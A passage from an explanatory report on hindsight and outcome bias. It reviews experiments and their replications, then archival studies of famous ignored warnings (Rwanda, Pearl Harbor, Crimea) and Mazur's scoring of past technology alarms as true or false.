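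In a third experiment, 94 students guessed what other students, who did not know the outcome, had answered. Guessers who knew an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher for it than guessers who did not. A reader deciding whether an official should have seen a disaster coming has a similar task.

The effect varied more between groups than the averages show. In the second experiment, three of the four groups who read about the Gurkha war came within three percentage points of the uninformed estimate. The fourth group, who had read that the war ended in a peace settlement, gave an estimate of 21 per cent, compared with an uninformed estimate of 12 per cent. Fischhoff could see no reason for the weak result except sampling error.

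He also asked students to rate the relevance of each fact in the passage on a seven-point scale. In one run of the Gurkha passage, the officers' hard-won caution scored 5.8 among students who believed the British had won, 4.1 among those who believed the Gurkhas had won, and 4.3 among those who knew no outcome. Fischhoff quotes Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian of the attack on Pearl Harbor, who wrote that after the event "a signal is always crystal clear". Similarly, someone searching a city's files after a flood may pick out the memo about the levee and pass over those about fire and subsidence.

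The bias also makes events that did not happen seem less likely than they once did. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how probable various outcomes were, such as a meeting with Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they asked the same people to recall their estimates. People remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events that had not. A reader of failed predictions may therefore think that a feared famine was never likely, even if it was a serious possibility at the time.

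### How well the effect has held up

*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 252 results from 95 studies. The average effect was moderate, at 0.39 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.36 to 0.42). If estimates follow a bell curve, a typical person who knows the outcome would rate it as more probable than about 65 per cent of people who don't. Effects were smaller for real events and case histories, which are closer to the material in a list of warnings, than for general-knowledge questions. The average may also be somewhat too high, because 83 of the 95 studies were published and journals have tended to prefer positive results.

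Researchers have since repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with much larger samples, with conflicting results. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021) reproduced the effect with 890 participants. The average effect was 0.60, according to FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. They also repeated a 1977 experiment by Paul Slovic and Fischhoff, in which people who know the result of a scientific study judge how likely it is to recur. In that replication, the effect was 0.40 with 608 participants, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*.

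In *Hindsight Bias*, Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025) ran the same Fischhoff experiment on 431 people in Brazil, after registering their plan. They found no significant difference between the judgments of people who knew an outcome and the judgments of people who did not. An exploratory analysis that pooled all the comparisons gave an effect of only 0.12.

The abstract of *Hindsight Bias* gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.37 for that figure, but this interval is probably a misprint. Such intervals are normally roughly centred on the estimate, and the midpoint of this one is 0.22. The upper limit could be a misprint for 0.17, which would put the midpoint at 0.12. A missing minus sign before the 0.07 would also bring the midpoint closer to the estimate. The Brazilian data contain a small hindsight effect after all if the whole interval lies above zero, but there may be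 none if it includes zero.

FORRT lists one successful and two failed replications of Fischhoff's experiment, which makes the evidence look worse than it is, because the two failures may well describe the same data. Pinto's 2024 study, like the Brazilian one, examined depressive symptoms, and the sentence reporting its null result is nearly the same as the one in the Brazilian abstract.

Sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap between 0.60 and 0.12. If Seda and colleagues divided their participants evenly into Fischhoff's five groups, each group had about 86 people. Comparing two groups of that size would detect an effect of 0.60 about 97 per cent of the time, and one of 0.39 about 70 per cent of the time. The effect was therefore probably weaker in the Brazilian study than in Chen's. Translation could have changed the passages, or participants could have read them less closely. A colonial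 war in Nepal may also mean less to some readers than to others. These are guesses, and the two sets of results give no reason to prefer one over another.

Fischhoff's review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), concludes that researchers have found the bias in many kinds of experiments and real settings. But it concentrates on studies "that the author especially likes", so it is a weaker guide than the meta-analysis to how often the effect appears. Taken together, this work suggests that hindsight bias is real, usually moderate in size, and sometimes too small to detect.

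### A flood, a bridge and a precaution not taken

Estimating the odds of a Gurkha victory differs from judging an official who ignored a warning. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) studied a judgment much closer to the latter in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*. In an experiment loosely based on a real lawsuit, they asked whether a city should have paid for a precaution against a flood.

Their 76 participants, all Stanford undergraduates, watched slides and listened to a half-hour recording by actors. In the story, the city of Duluth had built a drawbridge over a river that usually froze in winter. Ice or debris could jam under the bridge and dam the river. An operator on duty all winter could prevent this by raising the bridge. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would do about $1 million of damage, so hiring one was worthwhile only if the chance of a preventable flood was above 10 per cent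 a year. This follows a standard test of negligence in American law, which the judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Under that test, a defendant is at fault if the precaution would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability.

The story included a warning from an engineer on the city's disaster commission, who presented a memo that described the flood risk among other hazards and recommended that the city consider a winter operator. The commission's own chairman attacked the engineer as overzealous. A meteorologist testified that the river had risen to dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years, though never as high as the new bridge. A dock inspector had seen no boats break loose in ten winters, while a retired inspector thought it had happened four or five times in 40 years but could not recall the occasions.

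Participants in the foresight group heard this evidence at a planning meeting and decided whether the city should hire the operator. The others heard it at a trial and decided whether the city had been negligent. They also learned that the city had chosen not to hire the operator, that a barge and ice had then jammed under the bridge during a sudden thaw, and that the resulting flood had damaged a bakery.

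Only 6 of the 25 people in the foresight group (24 per cent) wanted the operator. On almost identical evidence, 15 of the 26 jurors in the ordinary trial group (58 per cent) found the city liable for not having one. The jurors also gave higher estimates of the yearly chance of a flood than the foresight group did.

Even in the ordinary trial, the judge told jurors to use only the information available when the city made its decision. Kamin and Rachlinski added stronger instructions for a third group. At the start, the judge asked these jurors to consider how events could have turned out differently. The defence lawyer asked them to imagine a winter without a flood and an operator sitting idle in a booth. At the end, the judge reminded them that hindsight is always 20/20 and told them to think of all the ways the event might have gone differently or not happened. Of the 25 jurors in this group,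 14 (56 per cent) found the city liable, almost the same share as without the extra instructions.

The samples were small, so the estimates are imprecise. Pooling the two trial groups gives 57 per cent, 33 points above the foresight group, with a 95 per cent margin of error of about 22 points either way. Knowing the outcome clearly made a difference, but the effect could be anywhere from about 11 to 55 points. The margin for the effect of the special instructions is about 27 points either way, so the results rule out the possibility that the instructions eliminated the bias, but not that they usefully reduced it.

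There is also some doubt about how the outcome changed people's verdicts. Among participants who favoured the operator or found the city liable, the average estimate of the flood's probability was about 16 per cent in foresight and 18 per cent in hindsight. Among the rest, it was about 7 per cent in both. Kamin and Rachlinski concede that some people may have reached a verdict first and then picked a probability above or below 10 per cent to match it. A trial also prompts people to assign blame, which a planning meeting does not. The instructions tied the verdict to the probability in both settings, which limits this problem but doesn't remove it.

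The experiment cannot show which group judged the risk correctly, because there is no true probability to compare their answers with. Kamin and Rachlinski note that people may underestimate dangers that have not yet occurred. If so, the planners were too relaxed and the jurors were closer to the truth. The testimony seems to support the planners, since the river had been dangerous in only about 8 per cent of years and something also had to jam under the bridge. But with real warnings, a gap between foresight and hindsight does not by itself prove that officials were right to do nothing.

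### Judging the decision by its result

Jurors in the Duluth case could blame the city because the flood had come to seem more likely. People also judge decisions by their results even when they know the exact odds, a tendency called outcome bias. Baron and Hershey (1988) demonstrated this in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* by stating the probabilities in each case and telling participants that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had.

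That condition is important because outcomes are often fair evidence. An outsider who knows only that a space shuttle exploded can reasonably suspect that someone decided badly. But once the outsider knows everything the decision-maker knew, the explosion is no further evidence about the quality of the decision.

In one of Baron and Hershey's cases, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation. It would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8 per cent of patients died from it. His doctor decided to go ahead. Twenty students rated this and other decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The doctor's decision averaged 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no and one was unsure, but the seven had given better ratings to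 the decisions that turned out well.

A case in their second experiment is closer to an ignored warning. A woman had a 5 per cent chance of cancer, and she and her doctor had agreed to treat it at once only if the chance reached 20 per cent. The available X-ray was so unreliable that even a positive result would have raised the chance to only about 17 per cent, so there was no point in ordering it, and the doctor did not. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated that decision −1.0 if the woman turned out to be healthy and −9.3 if she had cancer. But in a later experiment with the same case, the ratings barely differed, at −10.5 and −11.0.

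Baron and Hershey also used gambles, in which nobody could suspect hidden medical knowledge. A man could take $200 or an 80 per cent chance of $300. Participants rated the choice to gamble 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. If he took the $200, they rated his choice 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won, although he received the same amount either way. Critics could similarly praise or blame officials who pay for a precaution according to whether the storm arrived.

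Outcome bias has replicated more convincingly than Fischhoff's effect, at least for the bypass case. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) showed each of 692 people only one version of the case, so nobody could compare the two endings. Participants rated the doctor's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a death, a difference of 1.1 standard deviations. When the patient made the decision, the difference was 0.77 standard deviations. The researchers did not include a group that heard no outcome, so they could not separate extra credit for success from extra blame for failure.

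Aiyer and colleagues also found that only 44 participants thought outcomes should not count, whereas nearly all of the few students Baron and Hershey asked had thought so. Those 44 still rated the decision higher after a success. Most of the others apparently saw nothing wrong with judging by results, so reminding them to be fair would probably not change their ratings.

### Tested remedies

Telling people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect on it, according to *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research*. Kamin and Rachlinski cite earlier failed attempts to reduce it by getting people to try harder or paying them for unbiased answers. Across the literature, Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was, on average, no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it than in other studies. That average covers many methods, so it could hide one that works.

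The most promising way to reduce hindsight bias is to make people explain how things could have turned out otherwise. In 1977, Slovic and Fischhoff asked people who knew a study's result to explain how it could have come out the opposite way, which reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. Kamin and Rachlinski describe later successes in which participants had to give reasons other outcomes might have occurred, or list facts that supported them. Kamin and Rachlinski asked their own jurors only to think about alternatives, and suspect that this was too weak. They suggest a verdict form that would require jurors to write the alternatives down.

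A reader could do the same with a list of ignored warnings. Before deciding that Louisiana's officials should have acted on Ivor van Heerden's storm models, the reader would write down reasons New Orleans might have escaped a flood for another 20 years. For example, the storm could have turned east or arrived after engineers had strengthened the levees. None of these studies tested the exercise on famous disasters, where the actual outcome may be much harder to set aside.

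In a recent experiment, Weber, Albrecht and colleagues' *Hindsight Bias in Forensic Mental Health Novices and Experts*, participants rated the risk that a man who had killed his mother would reoffend after his release from prison. Psychology students gave higher ratings if they learned that he later committed a violent crime. Explicitly telling them to disregard the crime, because nobody could have known of it at the time, reduced this bias. Forensic professionals showed no significant bias. But the experiment had only 52 students and 49 professionals, divided among three conditions, and Fischhoff's similar instruction had failed. Weber and colleagues also note that the 2004 meta-analysis found no protective effect of expertise.

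Aiyer and colleagues cite 2016 work on outcome bias by Sezer and others, in which people judged decisions less by their results if they first had to consider what the decision-makers had intended. This approach suits cases with good records of what officials were trying to do.

The surest remedy for either bias is to hide the outcome from the person judging. Some legal scholars have proposed split trials for this reason, but jurors in a negligence case will almost certainly guess that an accident occurred. Researchers who score old warnings could hide the outcomes more easily, at least for obscure cases.

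### From supplied cases to compiled lists

In all these experiments, participants judged cases the researchers had chosen and did not search history for warnings themselves, so the results apply more directly to the readers of a list than to its compiler. They suggest that readers will overestimate how predictable each disaster was and judge the people who failed to prevent it too harshly. They do not show how many other warnings the compiler passed over, or what share of those came true.

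Hindsight and selection can reinforce each other. Suppose 100 cities build the drawbridge in the Duluth story. In each, an engineer writes a memo recommending a winter operator, and the city declines. The yearly chance of a flood is 7 per cent, about the average estimate among the planners who voted against the operator. After a typical year, seven cities have flooded, and an author looking for ignored warnings can find seven memos that recommended the right precaution. If readers react as the Stanford jurors did, most will find each of the seven cities negligent. But operators for all 100 cities would have cost $10 million and prevented about $7 million of damage.

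Hindsight plausibly also affects the search for warnings. Fischhoff's students gave more weight to facts that fitted the ending they knew, and a compiler who knows about a disaster may similarly count a vague memo as a warning. A compiler of failed predictions may read a hedged forecast as an unqualified prediction. To test this, researchers could give people the same archive, tell them different outcomes, and compare which documents they pick out as warnings. None of the experiments described here did this.

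Another difference is that Fischhoff chose events his students would not know, and they learned the outcome minutes before they answered. Readers of Clarke and Eddy have known for years that New Orleans flooded, and have seen pictures of it. The bias could be much stronger in them, or weaker if they also remember how uncertain things seemed beforehand.

Hindsight bias is also no reason to dismiss a warning that someone wrote down before the event. Van Heerden's models predicted that the levees would fail, and hindsight cannot have created that prediction. But it may lead readers to misjudge how strong the case for acting on the prediction looked beforehand.

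## What archives show about famous ignored warnings

Most people know a famous warning only from accounts written after the disaster. The original documents often survive, and researchers can use them to check what the author predicted, how sure the author sounded and who received the warning. Scholars have done this for several well-known cases and found that some of the warnings were weaker than their reputation.

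### Rwanda before the genocide

Between April and July 1994, Hutu extremists in Rwanda killed about 800,000 people, most of them Tutsi. A small UN peacekeeping force was already there to support a peace agreement between the government and Tutsi-led rebels. Rwanda has become the standard example of a catastrophe that governments knew was coming and chose not to prevent.

Christoph Meyer, a political scientist, kept hearing after disasters that people in power had disregarded good early warnings. He wondered whether the literature exaggerated the quality of the warnings and underestimated how hard it was to know whom to believe (King's College London, *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?*, 2019). *(Mis-)identifying Warnings and the Problem of Hindsight Bias*, a chapter in Meyer, De Franco and Otto's *Warning about War* (2019), therefore examines the sources that scholars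 cite as warnings of the genocide.

Their test separates indications from warnings. An indication is information from which a reader could infer danger, such as a report that a militia is stockpiling weapons. In a warning, the sender draws the inference and tells someone who might act on it. To persuade that person, the sender has to make claims about what is likely to happen (knowledge), why it should matter to the recipient (relevance) and what the recipient could do (action). A cable that lists recent murders provides, at most, evidence for a knowledge claim.

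Meyer and his co-authors found that most of the cited sources contained no actual warning, and that the sources were more ambiguous than later writers had claimed. They thought later writers had overestimated the warnings partly because of hindsight bias. They had expected the main obstacle to be a lack of will or ability to respond, but concluded that unpersuasive warnings were as big a problem.

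The best-known documents meet this test to varying degrees. In August 1993 Bacre Waly Ndiaye, a UN investigator of unlawful killings, reported that the massacres of Tutsi up to then might count as genocide under international law. His finding was alarming, but it was mainly about the past. A CIA analyst came closer to a forecast in January 1994, writing that renewed fighting could in the worst case kill half a million people. This was a clear knowledge claim, but it depended on the war starting again.

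The US embassy in Kigali, the capital, also warned Washington that massive political violence was likely. A diplomat who served there recalls in *The Foreign Service Journal* (2019) that the embassy did not foresee the scale or ferocity of the violence, and that the warning came "more out of intuition than from any hard data". *The Effects of Cognitive Biases on Early Warning* (Woocher, 2008) suggests that forecasters could have started from the death tolls of earlier massacres, which were in the low thousands, and failed to adjust far enough.

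The most famous document is a cable that Roméo Dallaire, the Canadian general who commanded the UN force in Rwanda, sent to headquarters in New York on January 11, 1994. An informant who trained militiamen had said he was under orders to register all the Tutsi in Kigali. He suspected the purpose was to exterminate them and said his men could kill up to 1,000 in 20 minutes. Dallaire planned to seize a hidden store of weapons within 36 hours. Headquarters forbade the raid and told him to take the information to Rwanda's president.

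Dallaire's cable counts as a warning because it told people who could approve a specific response about a specific danger. But it is more hesitant than its later nickname, the "genocide fax", suggests. Its subject line was a request for protection for the informant. Dallaire wrote that he had reservations about the informant's sudden change of heart and could not rule out a trap. He did not predict killing across the whole country.

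The cable may be enough for those who think the evidence was sufficient and only the will to act was missing. *Preventing the Bloodbath*, an article on the UN's role, takes roughly this position. Dallaire found the intelligence convincing enough to start planning an intervention, but his superiors held him back because they sensed that the major powers, above all the United States, were not committed to one.

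Later events support that position. On April 21, two weeks into the massacres, the Security Council voted to cut the force from about 2,500 to 270. By then governments had reports of killing on a huge scale and no longer depended on a general's informant. But many diplomats still mistook the violence for a return to civil war. After militants had killed ten Belgian peacekeepers, stopping massacres already under way was also much harder and riskier than raiding an arms store in January.

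The two explanations also overlap. A diplomat who expects no support for intervention may write a milder cable or leave out the recommendation. The lack of will to intervene would then explain why the file contains few firm warnings. Meyer and colleagues' audit gives good reason to reject the claim that there were many early, clear warnings, but it cannot show that clearer ones would have changed the outcome.

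As with the attacks of September 11, the number of warnings depends on how strict the test is. *Early Warning of Armed Conflict*, another study of the UN, notes that researchers often disagree about whether a conflict had early warnings because they apply different standards. A loose or a strict standard can be defended if the researcher applies it consistently. Someone who counts every report of militia training as a warning of the Rwandan genocide must also count such reports from countries where no genocide followed. Under that rule, a larger share of disasters would have had warnings, but a smaller share of warnings would probably prove correct.

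### Signals and noise at Pearl Harbor

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) is the classic study of this kind. Japanese aircraft attacked the US Pacific Fleet in Hawaii on December 7, 1941, and later inquiries uncovered many clues that officials in Washington or Honolulu had beforehand. Wohlstetter asked how those clues had looked at the time, among everything else the officials were reading.

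She called clues that pointed to the attack "signals" and all other information "noise". She concluded that the United States had plenty of relevant evidence but far more that was irrelevant. Before the event, she wrote, a signal is "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings". Nobody could have sorted the files into signals and noise in November 1941, because the sorting depends on what Japan did next. If the Japanese had attacked only the Philippines and Malaya, the clues about Hawaii would have been noise.

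In *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (2024), Regan Copple disagrees about what went wrong, arguing that the commanders in Hawaii, Admiral Husband Kimmel and General Walter Short, had ample warning and waited for certainty. Naval war games had begun with a Japanese carrier raid on Pearl Harbor. In December 1940, Rear Admiral Claude Bloch, who commanded the naval forces in Hawaii, warned in a memo that Japan's first blow would probably be an air strike there. The Navy sent a war warning on November 27, 1941, and knew that Japanese diplomats were burning their codes. At 7:02 on the morning of the attack, radar operators on Oahu saw a large group of aircraft approaching. The lieutenant on duty assumed they were American bombers and told the operators to disregard them.

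This is a stronger record than Rwanda's, but the items differ in kind. Bloch's memo named the place and the method nearly a year ahead, but gave no date. The radar contact gave the time and place, but less than an hour before the bombs fell. Copple describes the November 27 message as cautioning of a sudden move "in any direction", wording close to that of a message sent three days earlier. The November 27 message named the Philippines, the Thai or Kra peninsula and possibly Borneo as the likely targets. Kimmel could tell from either message that war was near, but the likely targets named on November 27 were thousands of miles away from him.

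Short responded to the warning by guarding against sabotage, which he took to be the main danger. He had his aircraft parked close together so that they were easier to guard, but this also made them easier to bomb. Copple notes that the Army and Navy in Hawaii were withholding information from each other, and that some of the Navy's information would have made sabotage look less likely. Short's mistake fits Wohlstetter's account as well as Copple's, because he acted on an ambiguous warning and chose the wrong precaution.

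Copple advises planning on ambiguous warnings instead of waiting for unambiguous ones. That may well be right for a fleet at anchor, which has a great deal to lose, but it has a drawback that is hard to see when looking only at December 1941. A commander who acts on every ambiguous warning will order many alerts that no attack follows, and his crews may take each less seriously than the last. In June 1940, for example, Washington ordered the Army in Hawaii onto full alert against a possible raid from across the Pacific, and no raid came.

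### How the record changes after a disaster

Wohlstetter could work from documents that nobody had rewritten since 1941. Most readers rely on later summaries, and psychologists have tested whether these summaries change once the outcome is known. Wikipedia is well suited to such tests because it keeps every earlier version of each article.

In the German-language chapter *Hätte die Geschichte auch anders verlaufen können?* ("Could history have gone differently?"), von der Beck, Oeberst and colleagues compared three versions of articles about each of 17 events. They used the last version before the event, the first version after it, and the version that stood eight weeks later. Because an event rarely has its own article before it happens, they chose articles on the closest subject, such as the Fukushima Daiichi power plant for the 2011 nuclear accident. Two people rated how strongly each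 version suggested that the event would happen, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very strongly).

On average, the versions from eight weeks later suggested the event much more strongly than either of the others. The versions from immediately after the event showed no such increase and often just briefly reported what had happened. Von der Beck and colleagues think this is because hindsight bias depends on having an explanation for the event, and editors had not yet written one.

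Before the accident, the Fukushima article had two substantive sections, one on accidents and one with technical data on the reactors. Eight weeks after the accident, it had new sections on the risks of the reactor type, design faults, poor protection against earthquakes and tsunamis, and concealed incidents. Most of the added information had been public before the accident. The additions may all be true, and readers naturally wanted to know about the plant's weaknesses. But someone who reads only the later version sees the dangers already organized and may assume that an ordinary reader in 2010 would have found them too.

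Six of the 17 events showed no difference between versions. The researchers therefore ran a second study with ten raters and 30 events, five from each of six categories: disasters, elections, official decisions, personal decisions, scientific discoveries and sporting events. Only the articles on disasters showed the effect. When raters had never heard of an event, they scored the earlier version of its article before learning what happened. This made no difference to the results, so the raters' own hindsight probably did not produce them.

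The result for disasters rests on only five events in the second study, and von der Beck and colleagues acknowledge that archived articles cannot support as firm a conclusion as a controlled experiment. Still, disasters are where compilers find ignored warnings. The bias was also hard to spot. In the first study, the researchers found only one phrase that openly presented an event as predictable. Events seemed predictable because the articles explained their causes in detail and neglected facts that had pointed the other way. Wikipedia's rules on neutral wording and reliable sources do little to prevent this, because each sentence can be neutral and well sourced.

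Biased articles also bias their readers. In several experiments, the group gave people a version of an article from either before an event or eight weeks after it. Those who read a biased version rated the event as more probable than they had before reading, and more probable than did people who had read an unbiased article or none. The Fukushima articles had over 130,000 views in May 2011. In her dissertation, *I knew it all along*, von der Beck (2018) also found that the distortion in a text is related to its author's hindsight bias. *What Determines Hindsight Bias in Written Work?* (Meuer, Nestler and Oeberst, 2023) reports one field study and three experiments on the causes.

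These findings extend Fischhoff's experiments, in which students judged the same passage differently once they had read an ending. Wikipedia editors change the passage itself after the outcome is known. A compiler who looks up Fukushima to find out whether anyone had warned of the accident will probably start from a version edited after the accident.

Historians could guard against hindsight bias by predicting what a file contains before they open it. In *Predicting the Past*, Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2025) propose that scholars publish what they expect unseen documents to show, with their level of confidence, and score their predictions when the documents appear. Britain's National Archives keeps many government papers closed for twenty years and then releases them. A historian who believes that officials had clear warnings of a massacre could state in advance how many cables in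 a closed file will predict the killing of civilians. If the file contains only reports of troop movements and rising prices, hindsight may have made the warnings seem clearer than they were. The method works only if the missing papers exist and are eventually released.

### Signs that were also there when nothing happened

An accurate record of the signs before a disaster does not show how strong those signs were as evidence. Robert Jervis, a political scientist who studied why US intelligence misjudged the Iranian revolution and Iraq's weapons, thought that official inquiries usually fail to assess this. In *Why postmortems fail*, Jervis (2022) observes that most high-profile disasters bring demands for an investigation, and that calls to find the missed warning signs begin before the investigation starts. Powerful people have a stake in the conclusions. The investigators also know the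 outcome, and they seldom compare the case with others.

Most inquiries leave out two comparisons. Investigators who find that troops had gathered on a border before a war should ask how often troops had gathered there without one. If they find that analysts clung to an idea, they should ask whether analysts who got other cases right did the same. Otherwise the inquiry may condemn habits that are common to good and bad analysis. Jervis notes that people can be "right for the wrong reasons and wrong for the right ones", and he thought the agencies were partly wrong for the right reasons on Iraq. Better analysis in 2002 would have made them less certain that Saddam Hussein had banned weapons, but would probably not have led them to conclude that he had none.

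The Yom Kippur War of October 1973 shows why the first comparison matters. Egypt massed troops near the Suez Canal before attacking Israeli forces across it. Copple recounts that Egypt had held a large exercise there every year since the late 1960s, partly to accustom Israeli analysts to the sight. A surge of troops in autumn therefore gave analysts almost no evidence about whether war would come that year, even though it seems an obvious sign in hindsight. In the terms used for hand-picked lists, its likelihood ratio was close to 1.

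Egypt added to the confusion by calling up reservists and then announcing that it had released 20,000 of them. Israel's military intelligence was mainly watching Egypt's airfields because it expected any war to open with a bombing campaign, but Egypt had dropped that plan. Israel's senior commanders realised that this was not an exercise only on October 5, when extra infantry brigades and munitions were heading for the canal. Those movements did distinguish 1973 from earlier years, but the attack came the next day, and Israel had counted on 48 hours to mobilise.

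An inquiry that looked only at 1973 could find real faults, such as the fixation on airfields. But it would have the same gap as the plot made before the *Challenger* launch, which left out the flights without damage.

Rwanda's neighbour Burundi is the natural comparison, since it had a similar ethnic division and had seen massacres in 1993. During 1995 and 1996, diplomats and aid workers repeatedly warned that Burundi would be the next Rwanda. A long civil war killed a great many people there, but there was no slaughter as large and fast as Rwanda's. It is hard to tell whether the warnings were false alarms or helped to prevent such a slaughter. Either way, they belong in any estimate of how reliable such warning signs are, but lists of warnings rarely include them.

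People are poor at supplying these comparisons from memory. Woocher points out that we remember the one coup that occurred more readily than the twenty that could have occurred but didn't. Analysts who rely on memory will therefore tend to overestimate the chance of the next coup. Woocher recommends starting from how often such events happen. In the decades before 2008, about two new major armed conflicts began worldwide each year. An analyst who learns of militia training in one country can then ask how much it should raise that country's share of the roughly two conflicts expected each year.

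### Grading a warning in parts

A verdict of "warning failure" can mean that analysts missed the threat, that their report did not reach ministers, or that ministers read it and did nothing. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) replaces this single verdict with three grades. The analytical grade covers whether anyone judged the threat accurately and in time, the process grade whether the warning reached people who could act on it, and the political grade whether they took it seriously. Each grade has five levels: full success, near success, moderate success or failure, significant failure and complete failure.

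Ikani applies this to Russia's annexation of Crimea in March 2014, which took the European Union by surprise. Ukraine's president had declined to sign an agreement with the EU in November 2013, protests followed, and he fled the country in February.

| Part of the process | What happened in the EU | Ikani's grade |
|---|---|---|
| **Analytical** | In October 2013 the EU's delegation in Moscow warned that Russia might use Crimea to respond if Ukraine signed. The EU had no intelligence collection of its own, and the annexation still came as a surprise. | Moderate success or failure |
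| **Process** | The EU consulate in Crimea reported troop movements in January and February 2014. The Polish and Swedish foreign ministers, Radosław Sikorski and Carl Bildt, warned their colleagues in the EU's main foreign policy forum. | Near success |
| **Political** | Other officials discounted the two ministers as hawks on Russia, and several member states had strong ties to its energy sector. | Significant failure |

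The grades make it easier to see what might have helped. More spying would have done little when ministers distrusted the people warning them. The grades also separate the quality of a warning from the size of the disaster. US intelligence foresaw Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 in great detail, and the Biden administration accepted the forecast. Ikani counts that as a success even though the invasion went ahead.

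But whoever grades the warnings still knows what happened later. Sikorski told an interviewer that he and Bildt were "literally begging" their colleagues, and that the records of the 2013 European Councils would confirm this. He recalled warning that Russia would "go further" if the EU left Ukraine to cope alone. This passes Meyer and colleagues' test for a warning because it makes a claim about the future and hints at what to do, but it mentions neither Crimea nor annexation. In a poll taken just before Russia moved, only 14 per cent of 905 international relations scholars thought such a step likely. A grader who did not know about March 2014 might have judged the unconvinced ministers less harshly.

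It also matters how often the hawks had been right before. Ikani attributes part of the disbelief to "cry-wolf syndrome", in which repeated false alarms make an audience stop listening. French and German scepticism about the US warnings in 2022 also came partly from the mistaken intelligence on Iraq. Ikani accepts that officials can properly dismiss a warning on its substance. Giving less weight to a new warning from the hawks was reasonable if most of their earlier ones had proved wrong and prejudiced if most had not, but Ikani does not count how many did.

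The scheme has no clear place for false alarms either. All three cases that Ikani grades are surprises that happened; the other two are the COVID-19 pandemic in Britain and Russian interference in the 2016 US election. Full analytical success requires an accurate judgment of the threat, yet Ikani also quotes the observation that most successful warnings look like false alarms, because people averted the harm. If Sikorski had given the same warning in 2010 and Russia had done nothing, the colleagues who dismissed him would have shown the same bias, but probably no one would have opened the files to grade them.

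## Collections of past warnings scored as true or false

In the 1970s Edward Lawless and his team searched American news coverage since the Second World War for episodes of public alarm about a technology. They found more than 200, and Lawless published case studies of 45, ranging from birth control pills to the disposal of nerve gas, in *Technology and Social Shock* (1977). In many of the cases scientists still disagreed about whether the danger was real, so Lawless could not have picked those cases for how they turned out.

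A generation later Allan Mazur, an engineer and sociologist at Syracuse University, checked which of the alarms had been right. His *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004) covers the 31 that concerned human health and leaves out the rest, which included a plant disease, a supposed cancer cure and a dispute over an antique statue. He judged 18 of the 31 warnings (58 per cent) valid and 13 false, according to J. W. Anderson's review in Resources, a magazine from the institute that published the book. The percentage is rough because there are so few cases.

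Lawless's 45 cases are probably the closest thing to a fair sample of warnings that anyone has scored. He meant them to be representative but followed no specific criteria closely, so nobody can now say why he included one alarm and left out another. He also excluded whole kinds of danger, including transport accidents, industrial fires, mine disasters and nearly all matters of government security. He may have preferred alarms that were hotly disputed or well documented. If he did, and such alarms are true more or less often than others, the 58 per cent figure is wrong by an amount that nobody can calculate.

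Scientists had also settled some of the cases before Lawless wrote. Thalidomide, a sedative that causes severe birth defects, had already injured thousands of children when the public heard of the danger. Such an alarm is more a report of harm than a prediction, so it is almost certain to count as true. In a collection of forecasts alone, a smaller share could well prove true.

Lawless's method also limited him to alarms that reached the news. An engineer's unpublicized internal memo could not have entered his files, whether the engineer was right or wrong. Mazur's publisher quotes a reviewer for Choice, a magazine for academic librarians, who pointed out that there is no comparable study of warnings that were neither heeded nor hyped but later proved true. Those are much like the warnings Clarke and Eddy wrote about.

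### How Mazur decided which warnings were true

Mazur asked whether each warning was true in light of later knowledge, separately from whether it had been wise at the time. He counted a warning as true if the hazard was real, regardless of how many people it went on to hurt, so a warning about a dangerous machine is valid even if shops removed the machine before it did much damage. This avoids much of the difficulty of telling averted harms from false alarms.

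He considered both sides where a scientific dispute was still serious, but he generally accepted the current position of bodies such as the US National Academy of Sciences rather than substituting his own judgment. He did not treat a case as undecided just because somebody dissented. Anyone who searches long enough, he wrote, can find experts to defend virtually every one of Lawless's warnings.

For some hazards, the evidence did not settle whether the warning was true. Half a century after the first warnings about very low doses of x-rays, scientists still did not know what harm, if any, such doses did. Mazur counted the warnings as valid because almost all regulators agree that people should avoid x-rays unless the benefits outweigh the risks. In the terms this report uses for other lists, the warning about low doses is unresolved. Excluding it would only change the result from 18 of 31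 to 17 of 30. But Mazur's rule is a poor way to judge whether regulators should heed warnings, because it can count a warning as true just because regulators believed it.

### Early signs of a true warning

Unlike Clarke and Eddy, Mazur studied false warnings as well as true ones, so he could check whether a feature was more common in one group than the other.

The clearest sign of whether a warning was true was its source. Warnings that reached the press from scientists doing ordinary research at a recognised institution were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen advocates. For example, scientists warned about shoe-shop fluoroscopes, x-ray machines that measured customers' feet, based on widely accepted evidence that high doses of radiation cause cancer. Early warnings about fluoride in drinking water, by contrast, came from politically active laypeople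 in Wisconsin who objected to it as "rat poison".

Invented figures that fit Mazur's totals can illustrate how useful this sign is. Suppose scientists raised 16 of the 31 alarms and were right about 13, while officials and advocates raised the other 15 and were right about 5. A scientific source would then appear in 13 of the 18 true warnings and 3 of the 13 false ones, for a likelihood ratio of about 3. Learning that a warning came from scientists would raise the odds that it was true from about 1.4:1 to about 4.3:1. That would help an official decide which reports to read first, but 3 of the scientists' 16 alarms would still be false.

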